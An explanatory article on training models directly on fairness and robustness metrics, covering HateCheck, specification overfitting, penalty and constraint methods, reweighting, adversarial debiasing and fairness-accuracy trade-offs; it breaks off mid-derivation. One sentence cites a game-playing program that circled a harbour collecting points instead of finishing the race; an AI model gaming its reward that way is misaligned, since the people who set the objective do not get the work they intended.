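# Training models directly on fairness and robustness metrics, and what it costs their main task

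## What does it mean to train directly on a fairness or robustness metric?

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it makes few errors on a set of training data. Developers then usually judge the model by its accuracy on new data. Many also want a property that average accuracy does not measure, such as fairness (treating demographic groups alike) or robustness (continuing to work when inputs change). One way to get such a property is direct optimisation, which means measuring the property and training on the measurement, either by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises or by adding training examples built like the test. This often works, but it can also produce a model that scores well on the chosen measurement and has become worse at its main task, or one that passes only the test it was trained on.

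Hate speech detection is a clear example. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on two collections of tweets that people had labelled as hateful or not. Fine-tuning means training a model further for one task. The two resulting models reached macro F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3 on the tenth of each collection held back for testing, which was respectable for the time. Macro F1 scores each class by combining the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's guesses for that class that are right, then averages the classes equally. The equal weighting matters here because only 5 or 6 per cent of the tweets were hateful, so a model could reach 94 per cent accuracy by flagging nothing.

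The researchers then tested both models on 3,728 short sentences of their own, covering 29 skills. One skill was recognising that a negation can make a hateful phrase harmless, as in "No Muslim deserves to die". The models got 12.8 and 12.0 per cent of the sentences testing this skill right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The score on the held-out tweets is the task metric, the main measure of how well the model does its job. These tweets are an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test set, which means they come from the same distribution as the training data. Accuracy on the negated sentences is a specification metric, which measures another property the model should have. The test sentences are not much like the tweets. They average under nine words, most come from templates, and more than two thirds are hateful. Such a difference between the training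 data and the data a model is later used on is called a distribution shift, and an i.i.d. test set cannot show how the model performs under one.

You also can't tell from the task metric how a model treats different groups. The two BERT models' scores differed by half a point on their respective test sets. But on sentences that differed only in the group they named, one model was right 35 per cent of the time for women and about 70 per cent for every other group. The other did worst on sentences naming disabled people, at 37 per cent.

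These results are for 2020 models, and the gross failure on negation has since disappeared. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran the same suite in September 2026 on four large language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966. A model that repeated BERT's errors on negation and made no others would score about 0.95, so none of the four can be failing that badly. The gap between groups has persisted. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often.

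### From a requirement to a number

Classifying 133 negated sentences correctly is a stand-in for a broader aim, such as catching hate speech while leaving harmless speech alone, or simply being fair. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) call such an aim a requirement, and the dataset or formula that stands in for it a specification. Many of the later problems start in the step from requirement to specification.

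*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses ideas from the social sciences to explain why the step is risky. Fairness, like intelligence or social class, is a construct, which means researchers cannot observe it directly and must infer it from things they can observe. Every such inference rests on assumptions. One of the paper's examples is COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But police do not arrest everyone who offends, and if they arrest members of one group more readily, that group's measured risk rises even if its members behave no differently. Another example, which involves no prediction, is the British benefits system, which made a faulty assumption when it inferred monthly income from payments. It added up a claimant's pay over a rolling month, so a person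 paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month.

A proxy can also be accurate for what it covers and still leave out most of the requirement. In measurement theory, such a proxy lacks content validity, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes as the degree to which a measure captures all relevant aspects of its construct. HateCheck has limited content validity by design. It covers seven target groups and single English texts without context, and it omits humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score on one of its tests shows only the absence of one weakness. In their results, a commercial filter called SiftNinja classified 96.2 per cent of the negated sentences correctly, far more than BERT, but it did so by labelling almost everything harmless and caught only 9 per cent of the hateful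 sentences.

A specification metric also doesn't show how much its part of the requirement matters in use. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services and sorted a sample of their errors by apparent cause. Negation accounted for at most 5 per cent of any service's false alarms, and counter-speech, which quotes or answers hate to oppose it, accounted for 6 to 9 per cent. The services may handle negation well, or the datasets may contain few negated sentences. Either way, training hard on negation would have addressed only a small part of the problem. Fairness poses a further difficulty because people disagree about what it requires, and competing formulas express their different views.

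Specifications come in two forms, and the way to optimise a model directly for one depends on its form. An example-based specification encodes the property in a set of inputs with correct answers, such as HateCheck or a set of photographs with noise added. A metric-based specification encodes it in a formula over the model's predictions. The formula needs no new examples because it can be applied to ordinary test data, for instance to compare how often the model gives each group a positive prediction. Roth and colleagues found the example-based form in 53 of the 74 papers they surveyed, most often with examples made by perturbing existing data.

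Developers can add examples directly to the training set, but they have to build a formula into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This is difficult when the formula measures a rate of yes-or-no decisions, because the rate changes in jumps and gradient descent requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Developers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth approximation of the metric, which is itself a proxy for fairness or robustness.

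### Three ways to use a specification

Roth and colleagues sort the uses of a specification by how directly it shapes the finished model.

Some researchers measure these metrics without training on them. One example is CheckList, a 2020 method for building suites of small tests for language software. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to catalogue failures in tasks such as sentiment analysis, but did not propose training on the results. The survey calls this "no optimisation", which is slightly inaccurate. Developers who compare many candidate models and keep the one with the best specification score are also optimising that score, though more weakly than gradient descent would.

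Direct optimisation makes the fairness or robustness metric itself a target. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) judge a classifier by its error plus a weight times its fairness violation. The violation is the gap between two groups' accuracy, computed for each true label and summed. Inoculation by fine-tuning (Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses examples instead of a formula. It trains a finished model a little further on a few items from a challenge set, a dataset built to expose one suspected weakness. Putting examples that match the evaluation into a language model's prompt also counts as direct, although it changes no parameters.

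Indirect optimisation pursues the same requirement with a method that is not based on the metric. A developer who wants an image classifier to withstand small malicious alterations might penalise it during training for reacting sharply to any small change of input, then test it against particular attacks that were not used in training. The survey cites Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) as an example of such regularisation. Two readers could classify the same paper differently, because a method counts as direct whenever the way of measuring the property inspired it, even if it uses approximations. The distinction is still useful in practice because the specification metric remains something like an independent check only after indirect optimisation.

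### The training objective

Most forms of direct optimisation fit one formula:

**total loss = L_task + λ · L_spec**

L_task is the ordinary loss, the average error of the model's predictions against the correct labels. L_spec grows as the model violates the specification more. The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much a violation counts relative to a prediction error. When λ = 0, the model is trained on L_task alone.

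*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) gives a simple example, in which L_spec is the difference between the average predicted probabilities for two groups. Using probabilities instead of final decisions keeps the term smooth. The term resembles the penalties that statisticians have long added to a loss to keep models simple. But those penalties are meant to improve accuracy on new data, while this one is meant to shrink the gap between the groups and may not improve accuracy.

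An invented example shows how λ affects which model has the lower total loss. Suppose one candidate model has a task loss of 0.30 and a specification loss of 0.20, and another has 0.34 and 0.05. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.320 and 0.345, so the more accurate model is preferred. With λ = 1 they are 0.50 and 0.39, and the order reverses. The two tie at a λ of about 0.27. Whether λ should be above or below that point depends on how bad a violation is compared with an error, which can't be calculated. Deng and colleagues likewise say they choose their weight according to how much one cares about the violation.

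The formula can include more than one specification. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) writes it with two fairness terms, one for equal treatment of groups and one for similar treatment of similar individuals, each with its own weight. Varying the weights traces out a Pareto frontier, the set of models in which no measure can improve unless another gets worse. *FFB* (2023), a comparison of fairness methods that act during training, found that users could generally control the balance between usefulness and fairness by adjusting such weights. It also found that fairness scores fluctuated far more than accuracy during training, so two models saved at different points in the same run may differ in fairness even when their accuracy is nearly the same.

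Example-based training fits the same scheme if L_spec is the average error on the added examples. When a developer mixes these examples into the original data, their share of the mixture acts as λ. If the developer instead trains on the original data first and the new examples afterwards, the second stage has no L_task term. The only protections for the main task are then the parameters inherited from the first stage and a second stage that is short or makes small updates.

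### Specification overfitting and its neighbours

Roth and colleagues call it specification overfitting when training on a specification metric improves that metric but degrades the task metric or other specification metrics. The name makes it easy to confuse with two older problems.

Ordinary overfitting is a gap between training data and new data of the same kind. The model has picked up accidents of its training sample, so its error is low there and high on an i.i.d. test set. A specification-overfitted model need not show any such gap. It may do very well on fresh negated sentences from the same templates, which it has never met, and the damage appears only when somebody runs a different test. Holding back part of the specification data, the standard defence against ordinary overfitting, is therefore not enough. (The specification term can overfit in the ordinary sense too, when a model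 is fair on its training data and unfair to new people.)

Choosing the wrong main objective is a different problem from specification overfitting. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). In one of their examples, a program trained to earn points in a boat-racing game circled a harbour collecting them and never finished the race. In another, Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". In both cases the main target was wrong, and the remedy was to replace it. Specification overfitting can occur even when the main objective is reasonable and the added term measures something worth having.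 The harm comes from how the two interact, so a smaller λ or a more varied set of specifications may fix it.

The definition is weak because it covers any loss on another metric, including one that the developers foresaw and accepted. If a hospital gives up a fifth of a point of average accuracy to halve the errors on a neglected group of patients, its model is specification-overfitted under this definition. "Overfitting" suggests a mistake, but whether a trade-off is a mistake depends on the size of the loss and the benefit.

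### What can happen to the metrics

Suppose a developer adds negated sentences to the hate speech classifier's training data. In the best case, the model learns how negation changes a sentence's meaning. Accuracy on negated sentences then rises, and so does the task metric, because the old model misclassified some real tweets that contain negations.

The target metric may instead rise while the task metric falls. For example, the model might learn to treat "no" and "not" as signs that a text is harmless, and so pass real abuse that contains them.

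A third possibility is that the model improves only on the tests it was trained on. It now handles "No Muslim deserves to die" and other sentences built from the same template, but still fails when the negation is phrased differently. Carry-over, the extent to which a gain appears on tests outside the training, is then close to zero. A developer who looks only at the trained metric cannot tell this case from real success.

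The training may also change nothing, perhaps because λ was too small, there were too few new examples, or the model lacks the capacity to learn the distinction.

Real experiments often give mixed results. *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) fine-tuned BERT on part of the HateCheck suite. Accuracy rose on the trained skills and on individual skills held out of training. It did not rise on whole families of related skills held out together, such as everything to do with negation, and the task metric on real tweets fell. Measuring only one of these quantities would have led to the wrong conclusion about the others. Roth and colleagues report that later work by the same two researchers, in 2023, found that optimising one set of specifications can have catastrophic effects on others.

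### How often researchers check

To tell these outcomes apart, a study has to report the trained metric, the task metric and at least one further test. Roth and colleagues examined whether published work does so. They searched the computer science bibliography DBLP by keyword across 17 major conferences and journals and found 1,172 papers from 2018 to mid-2023. They judged 442 of these relevant from their abstracts. They took the five most cited papers per year in each of three areas (language, vision and everything else), which gave 79 after allowing for overlaps and years with fewer than five papers, and dropped five on closer reading. Of the remaining 74 papers, 44 concerned robustness, 19 fairness and 15 specific capabilities, with some covering more than one.

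All 74 papers measure a specification, and 62 also try to improve one. Of these, 26 use only direct means, 27 use only indirect means, and nine use both. Six of the 62 do not report the task metric, so a reader cannot know whether the main task suffered. Sixteen contain no overfitting analysis, which requires either a second specification metric or a more detailed look at task performance than one average. An average task metric alone is not enough, because it can hold steady while a model improves slightly on common cases and gets much worse on rare ones. Only two of the 74 papers both compare several specifications and examine task performance closely.

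Roughly three quarters of the papers that tried to improve a specification reported something that could have exposed a side effect, which is better than the survey's warnings might suggest. These counts do not measure how often specification overfitting occurred, because a method may have caused no harm even if its paper lacked such an analysis, and a paper that included one may have used a second metric too similar to the first to reveal a side effect. The sample also favours famous papers and ends in mid-2023, before much of the work on training chat models towards safety targets.

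## How is a fairness metric put into the training loss?

Most fairness metrics are formulas that compare a model's predictions across groups of people, and two of them dominate the research on training. Write Y for a person's true label, Ŷ for the model's yes-or-no prediction and G for the person's group, with 1 standing for yes. Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive predictions at the same rate:

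**P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = P(Ŷ = 1), for every group g**

Equalised odds makes the same demand separately among people whose true label is positive and people whose true label is negative:

**P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y), for every group g and for y = 0 and y = 1**

The formula compares true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, compares only true positive rates.

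Demographic parity and equalised odds can conflict. The Adult dataset, a standard testbed made of US census records, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30 per cent of the men in it and 11 per cent of the women do, according to Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. A perfect classifier would therefore satisfy equalised odds but miss demographic parity by 19 percentage points. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, also object that parity allows a model to be accurate for one group and guess at random for another, provided both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. The case for parity is that the labels may record past discrimination, so matching them does not prove that a model is fair. Zafar, Valera and colleagues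 (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, adopt a ratio version of parity for this reason.

Deleting the group column from the data does not remove the gap in predictions between groups, because other columns carry much of the same information. Kamishima and colleagues cite a simple probabilistic classifier that gave men in the Adult dataset positive predictions about 34 percentage points more often than women. Without the gender column, the gap was still 28 points.

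### Why a rate has no useful gradient

A classifier typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A slight change in the parameters moves every score a little, but the decisions and each group's rate stay the same unless a score crosses the threshold. The gradient of the rate, which training would use to adjust each parameter, is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the crossing points.

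The usual approach is to train on a surrogate loss, such as the gap between the groups' mean scores. This can go wrong, as an invented example with a threshold of 0.5 shows.

| | Scores | Share above 0.5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Group B | 0.8, 0.45, 0.45, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| Group A, changed | 0.55, 0.55, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.525 |

At first the gap in decisions is 0.50, but the gap in mean scores is only 0.10. Training can close the score gap by lowering the 0.9 and one of the 0.6s to 0.55. The surrogate is then zero and no longer affects training, but the gap in decisions is still 0.50. Lowering both 0.6s to 0.4 instead would have closed both gaps, but the surrogate is zero in either case.

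A surrogate that rises steeply around the threshold approximates the model's decisions more closely. But it is flatter everywhere else, so scores far from the threshold get almost no gradient, which is the problem the surrogate was meant to solve.

Other metrics have the same problem, including accuracy, which is also a count. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, wanted equal accuracy for two groups of authors. They instead computed the ordinary smooth loss for each group, reweighted to balance the labels, and penalised the squared difference between the two losses. They describe this penalty as corresponding one-to-one with the accuracy gap. That seems too strong, since they also say that low loss and high accuracy do not correspond strictly, and two groups with equal average loss can have different numbers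 of errors.

### Adding a penalty

The most direct method adds λ times a surrogate to the task loss. Kamishima and colleagues penalise statistical dependence between prediction and group, which they measure by mutual information, the amount that knowing one tells you about the other. Their base model is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of a person's features and squashes it into a probability. The training data must include each person's group, and one evaluation of the penalty goes as follows:

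1. The model gives each person i a probability p(y | i) of each label y.
2. The method averages these probabilities within each group, giving p̄(y | g), and over everybody, giving p̄(y).
3. It adds up p(y | i) · ln[p̄(y | gᵢ) / p̄(y)] over all people and both labels.
4. It multiplies the sum by the penalty weight and adds it to the task loss. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total.

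The logarithm is zero when a group's average equals the overall average, so the penalty is zero when all the group averages are equal. Like the simple score gap, it cannot detect differences between groups whose averages are equal. The penalty is about 0.04 for the eight invented scores and exactly zero after the change to group A.

On Adult, raising the weight (η in the paper, which uses λ for something else) narrowed the gap in positive predictions from 0.189 without the penalty to 0.143 at a weight of 5, 0.050 at 15 and 0.010 at 30, while accuracy fell from 85.1 to 76.9 per cent. The objective has many local minima, points where no small step helps although better solutions exist elsewhere. In a test on synthetic data, the results became unstable once the weight passed 200. The method also has trouble with group variables that take many values. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues,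 addresses this limit with a mutual-information framework for intersecting groups and more than two classes.

Comparing whole distributions of scores, instead of only their means, removes the blind spot. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, do this with a penalty from December 2025. If p and q are the score distributions of the two groups, it is

**D(p, q) = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² · ∫q²) ]**

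which is zero only when the distributions are identical. In practice the method measures how similar each pair of scores is, using a bell-shaped function of the distance between them. It then compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity across groups. For the invented scores, with a bell of width 0.1, the penalty is about 0.84 before the change to group A and 0.81 after it, so training would keep pushing.

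The paper's experiments also show one fairness metric improving while another gets worse. On Adult, a small neural network with no fairness term had a parity gap of 16.5 percentage points between men and women and an equal-opportunity gap of 8.4. Penalising the difference in mean scores cut the parity gap to 1.3 points but made the equal-opportunity gap 139 per cent larger, which is specification overfitting between two fairness metrics. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty left a parity gap of 2.4 points and cut the equal-opportunity gap by 73 per cent, although its formula does not use the true labels. The improvement carries over only to equal opportunity. When more men than women have high incomes, a useful model that selects both at the same rate and finds the same share of high earners in each must have unequal false positive rates, so it fails equalised odds.

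Choosing the weight takes trial and error. Gupta and colleagues point out that λ can take any positive value and that the two terms need not be on the same scale, so no given λ corresponds to a specific amount of fairness. Liu and colleagues searched weights from a millionth to 150. On the Adult dataset, raising their weight from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but raising it further to 0.1 made fairness markedly worse. Gupta and colleagues avoid the search by training a second network that generates the classifier's parameters for any chosen trade-off, so a developer can look at the results before deciding.

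Penalties also work poorly for small groups, because neural networks train on small random batches. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty compares every pair of scores, so on the full dataset the computation would grow with the square of the number of people. It is therefore computed on each batch instead. If a group makes up 0.8 per cent of the data, a batch of 128 people will contain one member on average, and more than a third of batches will contain none, leaving nothing to compare. When there are a few members, the measured gap is mostly noise. Equalised odds makes this worse by splitting each group again by true label. Drawing the same number of people from every group helps, but the members of a small group then recur often, and the model may overfit to them.

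### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer may prefer to state how much unfairness is acceptable and let the training procedure find the weight. Zafar and colleagues do this for logistic regression and for support vector machines, which also separate two classes with a boundary. The inputs are the training data, each person's group and a tolerance c. The procedure minimises the task loss subject to

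**−c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) · dᵢ ≤ c**

where zᵢ is 1 or 0 according to person i's group, z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, and dᵢ is the person's distance from the decision boundary, negative on the "no" side. The middle expression is the covariance between group and distance. A small c forces group membership and distance to be nearly uncorrelated.

The optimiser gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier, which works like λ except that the optimiser sets its value. The multiplier is zero while the model is within the limit, and otherwise grows just enough to hold the model at the limit. For these simple models the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The paper also offers a reverse version, which minimises the covariance while allowing the task loss to rise by at most a set fraction. A firm that knows how much performance it can give up may find this version easier to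 use.

The tolerance c still applies to a surrogate. With two groups, the covariance is the difference between their mean distances from the boundary, multiplied by each group's share of the data, so a few people far from the boundary can again offset many people near it. Zafar and colleagues found that selection rates were more equal when c was smaller, but they say this relation is only empirical and depends on the classifier and the dataset. When they used race as the group variable on Adult, the category "Other" held 0.8 per cent of people, which was too few to estimate the covariance well, and the model did not reach equality for that group.

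With neural networks, the problem is no longer convex. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes training as a game between two updates. One changes the model to lower the task loss plus the weighted violations of the fairness limits, and the other raises the weights on the limits being violated. In a convex problem, the two settle on the correct solution. Otherwise they may have no point at which to settle, and training can cycle between accurate but unfair models and fair but inaccurate ones. If the rates are smoothed, the limits may also be too strict, or the model's actual decisions may fail to meet them.

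Cotter and colleagues use the smooth surrogate only to update the model, where a gradient is unavoidable, and update the multipliers using the true counts. In the invented example, the multiplier would still register a gap of 0.50 after the mean scores had become equal. It would keep growing, pushing group A's mean below group B's until the decisions evened out. However, the theoretical guarantee covers only a random mixture of models, containing at most one more model than there are limits. Cotter and colleagues also experiment with single models, which carry no guarantee.

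They prefer limits to penalties because a requirement to find, say, 80 per cent of positive cases in India means the same thing however many other requirements there are. When a penalty is added, the weights on all the others may need retuning.

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) tested how well optimisers meet such limits in practice. According to their review, no existing algorithm comes with guarantees for the general problem. They trained small networks to predict income from US census data, with a limit on the difference in average loss between groups. Loss is smooth, so this avoids the problem with rates, but it constrains the loss rather than the network's decisions. The first experiment used data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma in two racial groups, with a limit of 0.005.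 The table gives averages on validation data over five runs. For comparison, an untrained network has a loss of about 0.7.

| Training method | Task loss | Violation of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| Penalty, λ = 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| Penalty, λ = 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.445 | 0.007 |
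| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.447 | 0.007 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.475 | 0.015 |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.567 | 0.003 |

The augmented Lagrangian methods combine Lagrange multipliers with a squared penalty on violations of the fairness limit. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find a direction that serves both the task and the limit. Switching Subgradient checks at every step whether the limit holds. If it does, the update aims to reduce the task loss; otherwise, it aims to reduce the violation.

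None of the four got the average violation down to zero at its chosen settings. The two Lagrangian methods cut it by about two thirds for a modest rise in loss. Switching Subgradient came closest to the limit, but learned much less about income. The penalty rows show how abrupt λ can be: at 2 the network has learned the task well, and at 4 it has learned almost nothing. (This penalty acted on the difference in accuracy, not the difference in loss, which puts it at some disadvantage here.)

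A second experiment, on people in Virginia divided into five groups by marital status, had a looser limit of 0.05 and gave better results. The smoothed Lagrangian method met the limit almost exactly at all four settings tried, with losses between 0.530 and 0.542. An ordinary penalty on the same quantity also met it almost exactly, with a slightly lower loss of 0.512, but only after the researchers found the right weight. The violation was 0.030 at λ = 0.3 and 0.001 at λ = 0.4. On this evidence, the advantage of constraints is that they need less tuning, since they didn't produce better models.

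Meeting the limit also did not guarantee fair decisions. In the Oklahoma experiment, Switching Subgradient satisfied the limit best of all the methods, but the two groups' positive rates were on average 0.096 from their common mean on the training data, compared with 0.095 for the network trained without a fairness term.

### Reweighting the examples

Agarwal and colleagues avoid differentiating the rates at all. Their method, known as the exponentiated-gradient reduction, turns fair classification into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes cost more than others. The developer supplies training data with group labels, a tolerance ε, a cap B on the total size of the multipliers, and any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples. For demographic parity, each round has four steps:

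1. Each limit gets a multiplier. Let λ_g be the net multiplier for group g, positive if the group has been receiving too many positive predictions and negative if too few. All the λ_g start at zero, so the first round is ordinary training.
2. The method changes the cost of predicting yes for a member of group g by λ_g / p_g minus the sum of all the λ's, where p_g is the group's share of the data.
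3. The learning algorithm trains a new classifier on the reweighted examples.
4. The method counts that classifier's actual decisions and updates the multipliers through an exponential function, so that weight shifts quickly to the limits with the worst violations.

Suppose two groups are equally large, A receives too many positive predictions, and the multipliers are 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. Predicting yes then adds 0.2 to the loss for members of A and subtracts 0.2 for members of B. In A, the loss for a wrong yes rises from 1 to 1.2, while the weight on getting a true yes right falls to 0.8. In B, these two values are swapped. If the adjustment for A grew beyond 1, predicting no would give a lower loss even for people in A whose true label is yes, so the learner would in effect train on flipped labels.

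The rounds stop when neither a different classifier nor different multipliers would bring an improvement larger than a set amount. The output is a randomised classifier that picks one of the trained models for each prediction, so the same applicant could get different answers on different days. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that searches a grid of multipliers and keeps one model. This search takes little compute for two groups, but with four groups the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds.

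The tolerance ε limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that two groups can differ by up to twice the tolerance, because they can lie on opposite sides of the overall rate. With ε at 0.01, selection rates of 30 and 32 per cent would pass if the overall rate were 31 per cent. A higher cap B enforces the limits more tightly but can require many more rounds, each of which trains a complete classifier.

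A small group can dominate training because its share of the data, p_g, is in the denominator of the loss. For a group with 0.8 per cent of the data, a multiplier of 0.1 adds 12.5 to the loss for predicting yes. The fairness guarantee is also weaker for small groups. The possible gap between fairness on the training sample and fairness in the population is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so it is about ten times larger for a group of 100 than for one of 10,000.

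The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the best possible classifier for each set of costs. Cotter and colleagues object that this sidesteps the practical difficulty, and they have a point, because most learners minimise a smooth surrogate loss. The later counts of real decisions still show when the surrogate has failed, which a fixed penalty on scores does not. The original method handles yes-or-no labels and usually one fairness definition at a time; *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two classes.

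### Training against an adversary

The fourth method measures unfairness with a second network. If nobody can predict a person's group from the model's output, the output is independent of the group, which is demographic parity. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a predictor for the task alongside an adversary that predicts the group from the predictor's score. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the score helps it only by adding information about the group that the label doesn't provide. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people whose true label is positive.

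At each step the adversary's parameters move to reduce its own error. The predictor's parameters W move against the direction

**∇L_task − proj(∇L_task onto ∇L_adv) − α∇L_adv**

where L_task is the predictor's loss, L_adv is the adversary's loss, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to W. The first term improves the task. The second removes from that improvement whatever part would raise or lower the adversary's error, so that learning the task cannot help the adversary by accident. The third actively makes the adversary worse, and α sets how hard it pushes, like λ in a penalty.

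In the paper's toy example, the predictor sees a person's group r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u that tends to be higher in group 1. Ordinary training gives both inputs a weight of about +0.7. Training with the adversary gives weights of about 0.6 for u and −0.6 for r. The model has learned to subtract the group's average advantage from the measurement, and the difference u − r is independent of the group. The model needs r for this subtraction, so dropping r from the inputs could not have achieved the same result.

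Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalised odds on the Adult dataset. The gap between men's and women's false positive rates fell from 6.7 to 0.5 percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 8.3 to 1.1. Accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent. At first, training settled in local minima that were often closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. They fixed this by raising α steadily during training while shrinking the predictor's step size. They call the method "often touchy" and report that wrong settings make it diverge quickly.

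Its guarantee requires both networks to converge and the adversary to be optimal. An adversary that can use only a linear relation between score and group removes only linear relations. On the invented scores after the change to group A, such an adversary detects no difference between the groups, because their means are equal. But an adversary that predicts A for every score above 0.5 is right for six of the eight people. Zhang and colleagues gave their adversary an adjustable steepness around 0.5 so that it could detect such differences in decisions.

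Other versions give the adversary the model's representation (the numbers in a hidden layer) instead of its output. This is a stricter requirement, because if a representation contains no information about the group, nothing computed from it alone can depend on the group. But the adversary must now predict the group from hundreds of numbers instead of one, so a weak adversary may fail even when the information is still there.

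### When the group labels are missing

All four methods require training data that records each person's group. Agarwal and colleagues listed training without this information as an open problem in 2018. Some models also need the group for every new prediction. For example, Kamishima and colleagues fit separate parameters for each group. Zafar and colleagues keep the group out of the decision because American law may treat its use as discrimination in itself.

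Developers without group labels often infer them. Gupta and colleagues did not know the race of the people who wrote the tweets in their dataset, so they followed earlier work in using a classifier that labels each tweet's dialect as African American or Standard American English. They acknowledge that dialect is a weak stand-in for race and that the classifier makes mistakes. If the mistakes were random, mislabelling a fifth of each of two equal groups would shrink a true gap of 0.50 to a measured 0.30, and a tolerance of 0.03 would allow a true gap of 0.05. The mistakes are probably not random, since the dialect classifier and the toxicity model use the same words as input, and this makes their effect harder to calculate. Training can then equalise how the model treats the two sets of tweets while a gap remains between the two groups of people.

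## Does enforcing fairness lower accuracy?

A fairness requirement narrows the set of allowed models, so it can't raise the best accuracy achievable on the training labels and will often lower it. How much it lowers accuracy depends on the criterion. For example, if the true label is yes for 60 of the 100 people in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B, a perfect classifier selects 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B, missing demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

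To satisfy parity, the classifier must accept the same number of people, s, from each group. Even if it knows every label, it then makes at least |60 − s| errors in group A and |40 − s| in group B, and

**|60 − s| + |40 − s| ≥ 20**

The sum is exactly 20 whenever s is between 40 and 60, so at least 20 of the 200 people, or 10 per cent, get the wrong answer.

| Accepted from A and B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Accuracy |
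|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 (no constraint) | none | none | 100% |
| 60 and 60 | none | 20 wrongly accepted | 90% |
| 50 and 50 | 10 wrongly refused | 10 wrongly accepted | 90% |
| 40 and 40 | 20 wrongly refused | none | 90% |

The last three rows are equally accurate, although they treat people very differently. For groups of unequal size, the minimum error is the difference in true rates multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. If group B made up a tenth of the people, the minimum error at the same rates would be 2 per cent.

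A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds without losing accuracy, because its true positive rate is 100 per cent and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. Real classifiers make errors, so enforcing equalised odds can lower their accuracy. Suppose a model is right about 90 per cent of people in group A and 80 per cent in group B, whatever their true label. If nobody can improve the model for B, the only way to equalise the error rates is to make it worse for A, for instance by replacing its predictions for a quarter of A's members with coin tosses. Accuracy for A then falls to 80 per cent, with no gain for B. Better data on group B could remove this loss, but no amount of data can remove the 10 per cent loss from enforcing parity.

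### Why fairness criteria conflict

A risk score estimates the probability that a person's label is yes. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that three reasonable demands on such a score usually conflict.

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who receive a score of 0.7, 70 per cent have a yes label, and likewise for every other score.
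- Balance for the positive class: people whose label is yes get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people whose label is no get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions apply the idea of equalised odds to scores rather than decisions. All three requirements can hold together only if the groups have the same rate of positive labels or the scores predict the labels perfectly.

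The example of 60 and 40 per cent shows why. Let x be the average score of people whose label is yes, and y the average score of people whose label is no. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its rate of positive labels. Therefore

**0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 and 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4**

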